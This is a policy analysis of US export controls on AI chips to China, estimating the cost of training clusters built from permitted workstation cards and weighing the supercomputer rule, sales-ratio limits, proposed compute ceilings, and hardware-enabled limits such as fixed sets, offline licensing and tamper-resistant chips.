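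Little of the fourfold difference comes from the chips being smaller. The B30A was expected to have half the B300's performance at half the price, and IFP estimated in 2025 that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally capable one of B300s. The RTX Pro 5500 is far worse value, at about $38 per trillion operations per second compared with $18 for the B300. Lower utilization and failures add about another 40 percent to the cost of the chips, and the cards also need ten times as many server slots and network connections.

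The price gap helps explain why smuggling persists. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips sometimes sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At twice the price, the B300 cluster would cost about $180 million, still less than half as much as the legal cards. The RTX Pro 5500 would be cheaper only if a B300 cost more than $200,000. Black-market prices have been rising, and *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. Racks hold very different numbers of chips, so this figure can't be converted directly into a price per chip.

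The cost difference between the workstation-card and Ascend clusters is too small to be meaningful, because the Ascend's price is assumed and its utilization is uncertain. If Huawei's less mature software reduced utilization to 20 percent, the Ascend cluster would cost about $570 million.

### Which input matters most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the cost of the workstation cluster depends on each:

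| Change | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|
| None | 420 |
| The cards do training arithmetic at half speed, like gaming cards | 680 |
| Utilization of 20% | 660 |
| Twice as many failures | 460 |
| Electricity at 4 cents instead of 8 | 395 |
| No cap on the cards' arithmetic (TPP of 6,700) | 345 |
| $7,000 per card, the RTX 6000D's price in 2025 | 335 |
| Utilization of 40% | 310 |

(The two rows that change the cards' arithmetic speed also adjust utilization, because a slower card spends relatively less time waiting for data.)

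The cost depends most on each card's effective speed, which is its peak speed multiplied by its utilization. If the cards are slower, the cluster needs more of them, and each one adds the cost of electricity, a network connection and a share of a server. Neither peak speed nor utilization is known for a large cluster of RTX Pro 5500s, so the realistic range is about $300 million to $700 million.

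The increase in the card's price since the RTX 6000D adds about $85 million to the cluster's cost. Even at $7,000 per card, the cluster would cost three times as much as one built from B300s. Efficient software could save more than a return to the 2025 price, which gives Chinese companies a strong reason to invest in it.

Electricity makes up only 13 percent of the total cost, so cheap power doesn't make the cards competitive with B300s. A company that had to wait years for a grid connection would also find it hard to justify five times the power demand, but this is less of an obstacle in China, which IFP notes can generate several times as much electricity as the United States.

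### Chinese chips are scarce too

If a Chinese company could buy as many Ascends as it wanted at $20,000, it would have little reason to train on workstation cards. The cost is similar, the Ascends have much faster links to other chips, and buying them carries no risk that Washington will cut off the supply. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips at 400 GB/s each, and the company plans one with 8,192 chips for late 2026. Such links suit large mixture-of-experts models, the kind that workstation cards handle worst. (Epoch AI cautions that in the larger system, distant chips have to share connections, so the speed advertised for each chip isn't guaranteed between every pair.)

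The company can't get enough Ascends, however. Only about 320,000 of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 are the 950DT:

| Huawei chip, 2026 | Estimated number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower conventional memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | mostly Chinese HBM, some smuggled |

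High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would be about a million H100-equivalents, hardly more than in 2026. China's memory makers may expand faster than this, and forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output that IFP collected in 2025 ranged from 240,000 to 610,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI now estimates 880,000.

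The RTX Pro 5500 avoids this bottleneck because it uses ordinary graphics memory and Nvidia has its processors made in Taiwan. A Chinese company that buys one doesn't take an Ascend away from anyone else, so the cards mostly add to China's domestic supply.

TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese products will take nearly 90 percent of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. A large share is easy to win when Nvidia, the main foreign competitor, can hardly ship anything, so the forecast does not show that Chinese buyers no longer need Nvidia. Companies that had enough chips would not be ordering millions of workstation cards at $11,400 each.

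Software is another reason to pay for Nvidia's cards. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. An Nvidia workstation card runs the same basic software as an H100, so a developer has to work around its slow links but doesn't have to rewrite everything else. This advantage should shrink as more Chinese laboratories use Ascend chips and report the problems they find.

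### When the route makes sense

The route makes sense for a company that has money but can't get better chips. A training run on the scale of Grok 4 would take six months on about 390,000 RTX Pro 5500s. By the figures above, such a cluster would cost a little over $8 billion, less than a quarter of what ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have offered Nvidia for these cards. It would use about 13 percent of Nvidia's maximum expected production in 2027. Failures would be a serious obstacle, occurring about every eight minutes. No one has shown that independent groups of workstation cards can train a model near that scale.

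A company that can rent B300s at a normal price would be much better off training on those than on a cluster of lesser chips, but such alternatives have become scarcer. According to Downing, Nvidia now requires its cloud partners to meet a 51 percent quota of non-Chinese customers, which limits how many chips Chinese companies can rent abroad.

For inference, where memory bandwidth matters more, the cards are a less expensive compromise:

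| | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Price | GB/s per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro 5500 | 1.4 | $11,400 | 123 |
| B300 | 8 | $40,000 | 200 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4 | $20,000 | 200 |
| RTX 5090, US price | 1.8 | $7,000 | 256 |

A company has to spend 1.6 times as much on RTX Pro 5500s to match the memory bandwidth of a B300 cluster, and three times as much to match its training performance. The RTX 5090 is the best value in the table even at its inflated price, though it has only 32 GB of memory and Nvidia doesn't sell it in China.

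DCNN Magazine's *Study finds consumer GPUs can cut AI inference costs* describes a test with a similar result. Four RTX 4090s produced 62 to 78 percent as much output as an H100 at about half the operating cost, so each token cost between a fifth and a third less. The company behind the claims sells access to scattered GPUs, so it has an interest in the result, and a buyer paying 2026 prices for the cards would save less. The gaming cards were also slower to respond. The H100 nearly always began its answer within 55 milliseconds, while the cards suited work that can tolerate occasional delays of 200 to 500 milliseconds, which includes many uses, such as generating synthetic data and processing documents overnight.

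## Rules that limit the cluster or the total

The chip thresholds don't limit how many permitted cards a company can install in one building, but some other rules and proposals depend on quantity. The oldest, a 2022 rule, restricts chips of almost any strength if the buyer combines enough of them. It is hard to enforce because American officials can rarely check what a Chinese buyer builds.

### The supercomputer rule

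The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the supercomputer rule in October 2022, along with the first chip thresholds. It defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, or 100 on 64-bit numbers, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and 41,600 cubic feet is about the volume of a hall 20 meters square with a 3-meter ceiling.

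An exporter needs a license to send a chip to China if it knows that the chip will go into a supercomputer. The chip's own rating hardly matters, because one of the covered categories starts at 8 trillion operations per second, which any modern graphics card exceeds. BIS's rule *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* also covers maintenance and repair, so even a replacement card for an existing supercomputer needs a license. License exceptions don't apply, and BIS normally reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

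"Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, and a seller can't escape the rule by not asking. IFP explains that an exporter that sees warning signs must investigate them. If it can't explain them, it must drop the sale or consult BIS. BIS can also send an exporter a letter requiring a license, and it needs only an "unacceptable risk" that the chips will end up in a supercomputer to do so.

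### Did Tencent and DeepSeek cross the limit?

In April 2025, IFP argued that Tencent and DeepSeek had probably both built supercomputers from permitted chips. It calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach 200 petaflops. In a standard layout they would fill 85 racks and take up about 15,300 cubic feet, well within the space limit.

The calculation depends on what counts as 32-bit arithmetic. IFP used the H20's speed in TF32, a format for AI work. TF32 numbers take up 32 bits in memory, but the chip uses only 19 of those bits when it multiplies them. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is slower, especially on the H800:

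| | Ordinary 32-bit (trillion operations per second) | Chips to reach 200 petaflops | TF32 (trillion operations per second) | Chips to reach 200 petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 44 | 4,545 | 74 | 2,703 |
| H800 | 67 | 2,985 | 495 | 404 |

The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 had a peak of 137 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is below the limit, and about 1,000 in TF32, which is five times the limit. BIS's definition refers to "single-precision (32-bit)" petaflops, which usually means ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the case against DeepSeek looks weak. The company may have kept its cluster small to comply with this rule.

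The case against Tencent is somewhat stronger. IFP estimates that Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train Hunyuan-Large on fewer than 2,700 H20s, and thinks the true minimum is close to nine. With 4,500 H20s at 40 percent utilization, the run would have taken five months. That is slow for a large company but not implausible, and Tencent may not have used H20s for the whole run.

IFP's better argument is based on the size of the pending H20 order. The buyers would have had to split an estimated 1.33 million chips among 494 clusters by IFP's count, or about 290 by the more lenient one, to keep each cluster below the limit. Companies rarely build hundreds of small clusters if they can build a few big ones.

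BIS appears to have used this rule to stop H20 exports that month. IFP says in an editor's note that the government told Nvidia the exports violated the supercomputer restrictions. Nvidia says the government cited only a risk, which is all the rule requires to send such a letter. The letter is therefore not evidence that Tencent or anyone else had broken the rule.

### Inspecting a cluster in China

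To prove a violation, an inspector would have to count the chips, measure the space and decide which machines belong to the same system. IFP notes that the definition doesn't settle how much floor space to include or whether cooling equipment counts. An operator could also argue that a cluster falls outside the definition if its racks are far enough apart that no 41,600 cubic feet of the building contains 200 petaflops, however many chips the network connects.

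American officials can visit a Chinese site only if Beijing agrees. Since October 2022, BIS has been able to put a company on its Unverified List if the host government delays a check for 60 days. Being listed makes it harder for the company to receive exports. After another 60 days, BIS can start the process of blacklisting it. The rule gives companies a reason to cooperate, but they can't make their government do so. BIS doesn't appear to publish how many checks it carries out at Chinese AI data centers.

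IFP suggests that exporters should make their customers prove compliance. A buyer would account for every chip it had legally acquired, state the performance and volume of each cluster, and accept inspections during construction and at random afterwards. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 set a precedent by letting companies in many countries receive more chips if they agreed to inspections. But the government never enforced that rule, and a Chinese company has little reason to accept inspectors in return for cards it can already buy without inspections.

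Outsiders depend on what companies reveal. IFP based its cases on code Tencent had published and on DeepSeek's technical report. A company can avoid this kind of scrutiny by not describing its hardware.

### Half of American sales

The January 2026 rule on the H200 counts exporters' sales rather than the size of buyers' clusters. AMD's MI325X only just meets the rule's limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 (the limit is 21,000) and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s (the limit is 6,500 GB/s).

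The text in the Federal Register (2026) sets the quantity limit in terms of TPP:

total TPP shipped to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × total TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

Both totals are for the same product, and the American total covers the period from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. Since every unit of a product has the same TPP, comparing the totals amounts to comparing numbers of chips. If a manufacturer has shipped a million units of a model to American customers, it can apply to send up to 500,000 to China.

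The ratio discourages models made only for China, such as the H20, because they get no allowance without American sales. A manufacturer can't slow down an H200 and use the H200's allowance, because the rule defines a product by its TPP, memory and interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power. The manufacturer could also sell the slower version in the United States, but it would have to sell two there for each one it sent to China, and American customers can buy the faster version. BIS also describes the policy as covering only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026.

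The ratio doesn't cap China's total computing power. Each chip model has its own allowance, which grows with American sales, and chips that need no license don't count toward it. The exporter also has to certify that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. During a chip shortage, this condition may be more restrictive than the ratio.

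An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States. Applications to ship from any other country still face a presumption of denial, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States to reach China. The exporter also has to describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list any remote users based in China or seven other places. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's permission before giving undisclosed users any models trained on them.

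BIS expects the policy to add about 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate can't include much of the work of testing chips and investigating customers.

### A threshold that follows Huawei

In an August 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, proposed basing the controls on what China can make for itself. He also called for protection against "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips", a phrase that fits aggregation (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

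The first part of the proposal is a rolling threshold. Each year, US intelligence agencies would assess the best AI chip that China produces in commercially relevant numbers. BIS would record that chip's TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, and allow American companies to sell chips that are at most marginally better. The letter doesn't define "marginally" or specify how many chips would be commercially relevant.

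In late 2026, the benchmark might be Huawei's Ascend 950DT, with a TPP of about 8,000 and memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s. The RTX Pro 5500 would be well under both figures if its TPP is 4,750, but it could still exceed the benchmark's performance density, depending on the size of Huawei's dies. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, would be far over the benchmark's TPP. A rolling threshold would therefore be stricter than the January 2026 rule for the best chips and looser than the current thresholds for weaker ones.

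The second part is a ceiling, which would keep China's total computing power at or below 10 percent of America's. China's total would be the sum of its own production and the chips it imports, so

permitted imports = 0.1 × US total − Chinese production.

The letter doesn't specify whether this applies to everything installed or only to each year's additions. Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's output equals 23 million H100s allows a rough calculation for additions in 2026. Chinese production is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, if China's other designers make half as many chips as Huawei and their chips are as powerful.

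| Millions of H100-equivalents | The US gets half of Nvidia's output | The US gets three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| US additions | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Ceiling for China | 1.15 | 1.73 |
| Chinese production | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Room for imports | none | about 0.4 |

China could import about 1.3 million RTX Pro 5500s in the second case and none in the first. Counting American chips from companies other than Nvidia would raise the ceiling, and counting smuggled chips would use up some of it.

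The result is so sensitive because it is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. Moolenaar cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million for 2026. An error of a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents in the intelligence assessment could open or close the Chinese market for a year.

The two parts would also have opposite effects as Huawei improved its chips and made more of them. The threshold would let Nvidia sell better chips to China, but the ceiling would let it sell fewer. Fewer sales would work against another of Moolenaar's aims, keeping China dependent on American hardware.

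### Renting chips abroad

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on rented computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. Its limit of 12,000,000 TPP applies to all linked data centers combined, as Morrison Foerster explains, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting chips among sites. Permitted workstation cards still appear to fall outside the rule.

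### A test with 50,000 workstation cards

Suppose a company in China wants to build a cluster of 50,000 RTX Pro 5500s, each with a TPP of 4,750. The cards would cost $570 million and have the same total TPP as 15,000 H100s.

| Measure | Would it apply? | Who could detect the cluster? | Cost to sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer rule | yes, in a normal layout | the seller, by asking; otherwise intelligence agencies | customer checks, and probably the sale |
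| H200 rule | no, the cards need no license | nobody has to look | none |
| Rolling threshold | probably not | the chip's specifications are enough | small |
| 10 percent ceiling | only if BIS counts permitted cards | BIS, from sales records | reporting, and the risk of a full quota |
| November 2026 rule | apparently not | the data center's operator, if it applied | none for these cards |

The supercomputer rule is the only one of these that clearly covers the cluster. CG Channel's *NVIDIA launches 72GB RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell GPU* lists ordinary 32-bit speeds of 65 trillion operations per second for the RTX Pro 5000 and 125 trillion for the RTX Pro 6000. Judging by its core count, the RTX Pro 5500 should reach at least 100 trillion. Capping its AI arithmetic, as on the RTX 5090D, would barely change that speed, because graphics work relies on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The cluster would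 therefore peak at about 5,000 petaflops, 25 times the limit.

About 2,000 of the workstation cards would reach the 200-petaflop limit, with the AI performance of only 600 H100s by TPP. A company could connect almost 3,000 H800s before reaching the same limit. The rule is about five times as strict for the workstation cards because it measures a kind of arithmetic that matters much more for graphics than for AI.

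By IFP's reasoning, the actual orders for these cards should have raised more suspicion than the H20 order did. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would need about 1,500 separate clusters to keep three million cards under the limit. The companies could say they want the cards mainly for inference, which runs well on small clusters, but 1,500 is still a lot. BIS could send Nvidia a letter like the one about the H20, but none had become public by early December 2026.

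Nobody has to report an order for permitted cards, so officials may learn of one only from the press. The day after Reuters revealed the orders, HardverFokusz's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026) noted that the companies had not officially confirmed them. A seller would find it hard to claim ignorance if one customer ordered 50,000 cards for a single site, but easier if several distributors placed the orders.

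Asking the customer what it plans to build costs the seller very little compared with a $570 million sale. But if the answer means the seller needs a license, BIS would probably refuse it, and the seller would lose the sale. By the wording of the rule, the weaker workstation card would face a presumption of denial, while an application for RTX 5090s would get a case-by-case review because they are in the advanced-chip categories but not designed for data centers.

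BIS could also extend the H200 rule's sales ratio to permitted cards. Nvidia would then have to sell two RTX Pro 5500s in the United States before it could send one to China, so an order for three million would require six million US sales first. BIS could check this from sales records without finding or inspecting a cluster. The ratio would hardly affect a gaming card like the RTX 5080, which Americans buy in large numbers. It would probably rule out most sales of the RTX Pro 5500 to China, because American customers can buy the RTX Pro 6000, which has more memory and bandwidth.

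## Limits built into the card: the mining limiter and the fixed-set proposal

American officials can rarely inspect a cluster in China, but a manufacturer could build a limit into every card before selling it. Nvidia did this with gaming cards in 2021 to discourage cryptocurrency mining, and the limit lasted a little over a year. Researchers have since proposed limits for AI chips that would be harder to remove.

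### The mining limiter

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying gaming cards faster than Nvidia could make them. To mine Ethereum, the most popular choice at the time, a card repeated one calculation with different inputs, and certain results earned coins. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that Nvidia's new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at half speed. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of processors instead.

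PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports that the card's driver looked for specific features of the Ethereum calculation. An Nvidia spokesman said the limit didn't depend on the driver alone. The driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked each other through a "secure handshake", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

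The limiter first failed in mid-March, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, when Nvidia itself accidentally released a driver for developers that removed it in some configurations. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* describes the later driver that restored it, but Nvidia couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. Over the following year, mining programs recovered more and more of the lost speed, and by May 2022 they ran at full speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

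Mining remained profitable even while the limiter worked. An RTX 3060 could still earn up to $7 a day (Broekhuijsen, *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*). At that rate, the card would have paid back its $329 launch price in about seven weeks, not counting electricity. Miners could also switch to coins the limiter didn't affect. An early report that Chinese miners had bypassed the limiter on eight RTX 3060s was wrong, because the cards were apparently mining one of those coins (TweakTown, *No, GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining hash rate limiter wasn't bypassed*).

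### Recognizing AI training is harder

Ethereum mining was an easy target for Nvidia's limiter because every miner had to run the same calculation, and the network would have rejected anything else. Training is harder to recognize because a developer can change the number format, the size of the matrices and the order of the work. Inference uses the same matrix multiplications, and so do many games, which run small neural networks to sharpen the picture. A limiter designed to detect training would therefore either miss some of it or slow down other programs.

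Nvidia's practice of halving the speed of training arithmetic on gaming cards is a better precedent. It slows one kind of operation in every program, so the card doesn't have to identify what kind of program is running. Researchers who trained models on RTX 4090s in 2025 still had to work at the lower speed. Nvidia's block on direct transfers between gaming cards has been less durable, since the Puro-2B team got around it with modified drivers.

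A large AI company would also be a more capable opponent than most miners were. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives its lowest effectiveness rating to measures that a moderately resourced adversary can defeat alone. The mining limiter would get that rating, and export controls have to work against companies that may have a government's help.

### RAND's fixed set

In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that it could exempt chips with such features from the controls. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, responded in January 2024 with the working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. One of its proposals is the fixed set, which would let a buyer have powerful chips but not combine them into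 a large cluster.

Under the fixed-set proposal, the manufacturer assembles a group of chips, called a pod, and authorizes each chip to communicate at high speed only with the others in the pod. The 2022 export rule, by contrast, set one limit on a chip's total link speed, whatever the chip was connected to. A pod might be a single server or several racks, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the right size as an open question.

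The chips then need a way to recognize each other. Each chip can hold a secret key that its owner can't read. The chip uses this key to sign a random message from another chip, which checks the signature with a matching public key. The second chip refuses the connection if the signature is wrong or the first chip isn't on its list. Each chip also checks its own firmware and shuts down if someone has altered the firmware or connected additional chips.

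The chips still need some bandwidth outside the pod for tasks such as loading data and saving results. One figure for this bandwidth, less than 1 GB/s, comes from the bureau's request for comment, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. By comparison, an H100's NVLink connections carry 900 GB/s.

A permanent list makes repairs difficult. At the rate Meta recorded with its H100s, a pod of 256 chips would have an interruption about every eight days. Not every interruption means a dead chip, but the operator would sometimes need a replacement that the other chips accept. O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe an adjustable cap, which limits how many chips can connect rather than which ones. A regulator or another trusted party could change the cap later. This is more practical, but an attacker might forge an instruction to raise it.

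### What 1 GB/s would do to a data-center cluster

Ansari found no quantitative analysis of how low the outside bandwidth would have to be to prevent frontier training. A rough calculation can use the cluster of 4,096 H100s that trains a 70-billion-parameter model, assuming that each eight-chip server is a fixed set and each chip can send 1 GB/s outside it.

Tensor parallelism stays inside the server, so it's unaffected. But in every step each chip sends about 9 GB to average the gradients, which would take nine seconds. The arithmetic takes 1.6 seconds, so the cluster would run at about 15 percent of its normal speed. The developer could respond by making the batch ten times as large, about the size DeepSeek used for V3. The arithmetic would then take 16 seconds per step while the exchange would still take nine, so the cluster would run at more than 60 percent of its normal speed.

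Low-communication training would recover most of the rest. Ansari cites this as a reason to doubt that limits on links will stay useful, and the evidence has since become stronger. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the ordinary internet on separate groups of B200s, nearly demonstrates how to train across fixed sets.

These methods still reduce throughput or some quality, but that matters little if the loss is a few percent. The bandwidth limit would be a greater obstacle for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3's traffic between servers took about as long as its arithmetic when each chip could use up to 50 GB/s. At 1 GB/s it would take about 50 times as long, and averaging gradients less often wouldn't help. A developer would have to keep each layer's experts inside a pod or go back to dense models, which need much more arithmetic. So a fixed set of eight chips would make frontier training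 considerably more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

### A fixed set of one

Permitted cards need no license, so their makers have no reason to accept a fixed set in exchange for an exemption. BIS would have to make the feature a condition of keeping their current exemption. CNAS suggests something similar for gaming cards. The government could let manufacturers export them freely if tamper-resistant bandwidth limits made them useless for large-scale training.

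A gaming card has no fast links to restrict. An H100's NVLink ports carry only traffic between chips, so Nvidia could encrypt all of it and give the keys only to chips in the same pod. A gaming card has a single PCIe connection for everything, and data from another card usually reaches it through the host computer's memory. The card can't distinguish data sent by a neighboring card from game data read off the disk. It also can't encrypt its traffic so that only other cards can read it, because the computer's processor has to read it too.

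O'Gara and colleagues mention PCIe as a way around a limit on NVLink, and suggest that manufacturers could discourage this by slowing PCIe's response time. On a gaming card PCIe is the only route, so the restriction would have to cover all of the card's traffic, which would in effect make each card a fixed set of one.

*Understanding Multi-GPU Topologies Within a Single Host* (Denneman, 2026) explains that shared components already slow the PCIe traffic that passes through them. Engineers get around this with long pipelines, so a cap would have to disrupt those pipelines to make much difference.

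### How low the cap would have to be

Suppose a company trains the 70-billion-parameter model on RTX 4090s rebuilt with 48 GB of memory. Each copy of the model runs on a pipeline of 32 cards and processes 120 pieces of 4,096 tokens per step. At peak speed, a card takes about 0.33 seconds to do its share of the work on one piece. In that time it has to send 134 MB, half forward to the next card and half back to the previous one. That averages 0.4 GB/s, about one-eightieth of what its PCIe connection can carry in each direction.

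At the end of each step, every card also sends about 9 GB to average the gradients. The table shows training speed under different caps as a percentage of the uncapped speed. The last column is for copies that average their results only every 30 steps.

| Cap in each direction (GB/s) | Averaging at every step | Averaging every 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 | 80% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 85% |
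| 0.25 | 39% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 23% |

The calculation assumes that cards can send data while they compute and that nothing else slows them down. In practice a card runs below its peak, so it would need less bandwidth and a given cap would slow it less. Developers could also halve the pipeline's traffic by sending the numbers between layers in 8-bit format. A cap would slow faster cards more. An RTX Pro 5500, with a TPP of 4,750, would need about 0.7 GB/s to keep up if it runs training arithmetic at full speed.

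A cap of 1 GB/s would therefore reduce throughput by between a tenth and a fifth for a company that trains dense models on gaming cards, and the company could make up the loss by buying more cards. Halving throughput even when the copies rarely synchronize would require a cap slightly below 0.25 GB/s, less than 1 percent of the connection's speed.

Some other methods would fail even at a much higher cap. RoundPipe would have to send a card 1.75 GB of 16-bit numbers for each layer of this model. Spreading a mixture-of-experts model across cards would also be unworkable at 1 GB/s.

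The cap would barely limit inference, which is the main reason Chinese companies want the RTX Pro 5500. Even if a company splits a model across cards in a pipeline, each card passes only 16 KB per token to the next.

### What the cap would do to everyone else

Games load textures and scenery over the same connection. The "no cap" column in this table assumes that a fast disk supplies 7 GB/s:

| | No cap | 1 GB/s | 0.25 GB/s |
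|---|---|---|---|
| Loading 16 GB of game data | 2 seconds | 16 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Loading a 30 GB language model | 4 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Gaming laptop, 2,560 × 1,600 pixels | 240 frames per second | 61 | 15 |
| Editing 4K video in 16-bit color | 24 frames per second | 15 | 4 |

The laptop row applies to the many laptops whose graphics chip sends finished frames to the screen through the main processor. The video row applies if the editing program copies every frame back from the card.

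A cap would affect play as well as loading times, because large games keep loading scenery while the player moves. At 60 frames per second, a cap of 1 GB/s allows only about 17 MB per frame, and 0.25 GB/s allows about 4 MB. Players would see blurry surfaces or stuttering. Scientific programs whose data doesn't fit in the card's memory could run dozens of times slower. Copying files between disks wouldn't slow down, because that traffic doesn't go through the graphics card.

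A cap would therefore have to ruin the card for many of its ordinary buyers before it seriously hindered a well-designed training pipeline.

Restricting only the data that leaves the card might work better. In training, a card sends about as much data as it receives, but in a desktop game it receives a lot and sends little back, because the picture leaves through the display cable. A limit on outgoing data would therefore spare desktop gamers, though not laptop users or video editors.

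The limit could also apply to total data rather than speed. In the example, each card sends about 1,800 GB an hour, or 1,200 GB if the copies average their results only every 30 steps. A desktop gaming card could work with a small fraction of that. O'Gara and colleagues list PCIe volume among the things a chip could measure, but as part of a licensing system rather than a fixed set.

### Offline licensing

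Kulp and colleagues' other main proposal, offline licensing, limits how much work a chip can do rather than which chips it can communicate with. O'Gara and colleagues divide the licensing system into a license, a meter and a throttle.

The license is a small file that permits a certain amount of work. The regulator or manufacturer signs it with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a public key that nobody can change. The file also contains the chip's identification number, so the owner can't use it on other chips, and a serial number that goes up with each new license. The chip stores the last serial number and rejects any lower one, which prevents the owner from reusing old licenses.

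The meter then measures the chip's work. It could count arithmetic operations, energy or data transfers, but clock cycles are simpler and harder to falsify. Once the chip has used up its allowance, the throttle slows it down or turns it off. According to Ansari, RAND suggested slowing the chip to 1 percent of normal performance. An H100 would then perform about 10 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than a tenth of an RTX 4090's speed in training.

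The system is "offline" because the chip itself checks the license, without needing an internet connection. The regulator can't switch a chip off at will, but it can refuse to issue the next license. Intel already sells some server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a license.

Offline licensing is useful against aggregation because it applies no matter how the chips communicate, so low-communication training doesn't evade it. It also covers inference. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a company could get around a fixed set by running separate copies of a model on separate pods and compromising only a few chips to carry the averaged gradients between pods. To get around licensing, it would have to compromise every chip it wanted to use.

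Deciding who gets a renewal is harder for permitted cards than for smuggled ones. The regulator can deal with smuggled chips by refusing anyone who can't show that the chips are where they should be, but a card that Nvidia sold legally to ByteDance is already in the right place. The regulator would have to decide how much total computing ByteDance may have, and the US has no such limit for permitted chips.

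Every card could instead have the same allowance of clock cycles. If it covered six hours of use a day, most gamers would never notice the limit, and a company that trained around the clock would need four times as many cards. But artists who render overnight would also run out, and somebody would have to supply licenses to tens of millions of owners for years.

Foreign governments would also object to a system that lets the US government decide whether their computers keep working. Ansari considers this a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about hidden features in the H20 even though no such system was required at the time.

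### Protection against the owner

Limits built into a card would have to withstand the card's owner, who can take the chip apart in a laboratory, whereas most security features protect the owner from outsiders. Nvidia's H100 already verifies its firmware and can prove its identity with a built-in key, but CNAS doubts that these features would withstand an attacker with physical access. O'Gara and colleagues add that electron microscopes and ion beams, which can read or alter a chip's circuits, are getting cheaper.

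CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection. According to Ansari's summary of the research, it would then take about four more years before enough chips in use had that protection.

The circuits are small. In one design that Ansari describes, a block that checks licenses uses fewer than 40,000 transistors. A chip could contain 10,000 such blocks, each controlling an essential function, so that an attacker would have to disable all of them. Together the blocks would use about 400 million transistors, which is half a percent of the transistors in an H100, or a little over 1 percent of those in the smaller chip in an RTX 5070.

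Physical protection is harder to fit on a gaming card. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) seeks a design that manufacturers could deploy by 2027. In Ansari's account of this approach, a second processor sits with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and checks the data that goes in and out. Opening the enclosure erases its keys or permanently disables the chip. The enclosure has to let out the heat of a chip that can draw 600 watts, and it must almost never give a false alarm, because even rare ones would interrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips. An extra $50 per chip would add 0.2 percent to the price of a $25,000 H100 but 9 percent to that of a $549 RTX 5070.

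A cheaper measure would target the workshops that rebuild gaming cards for data centers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components so that a chip won't work with a board or memory it didn't come with. This would stop a workshop from moving the chip to a compact server board or doubling its memory, unless the workshop could defeat the check. It would also stop honest repairers from replacing a broken memory chip. It wouldn't affect the RTX Pro 5500, which has enough memory without being rebuilt.

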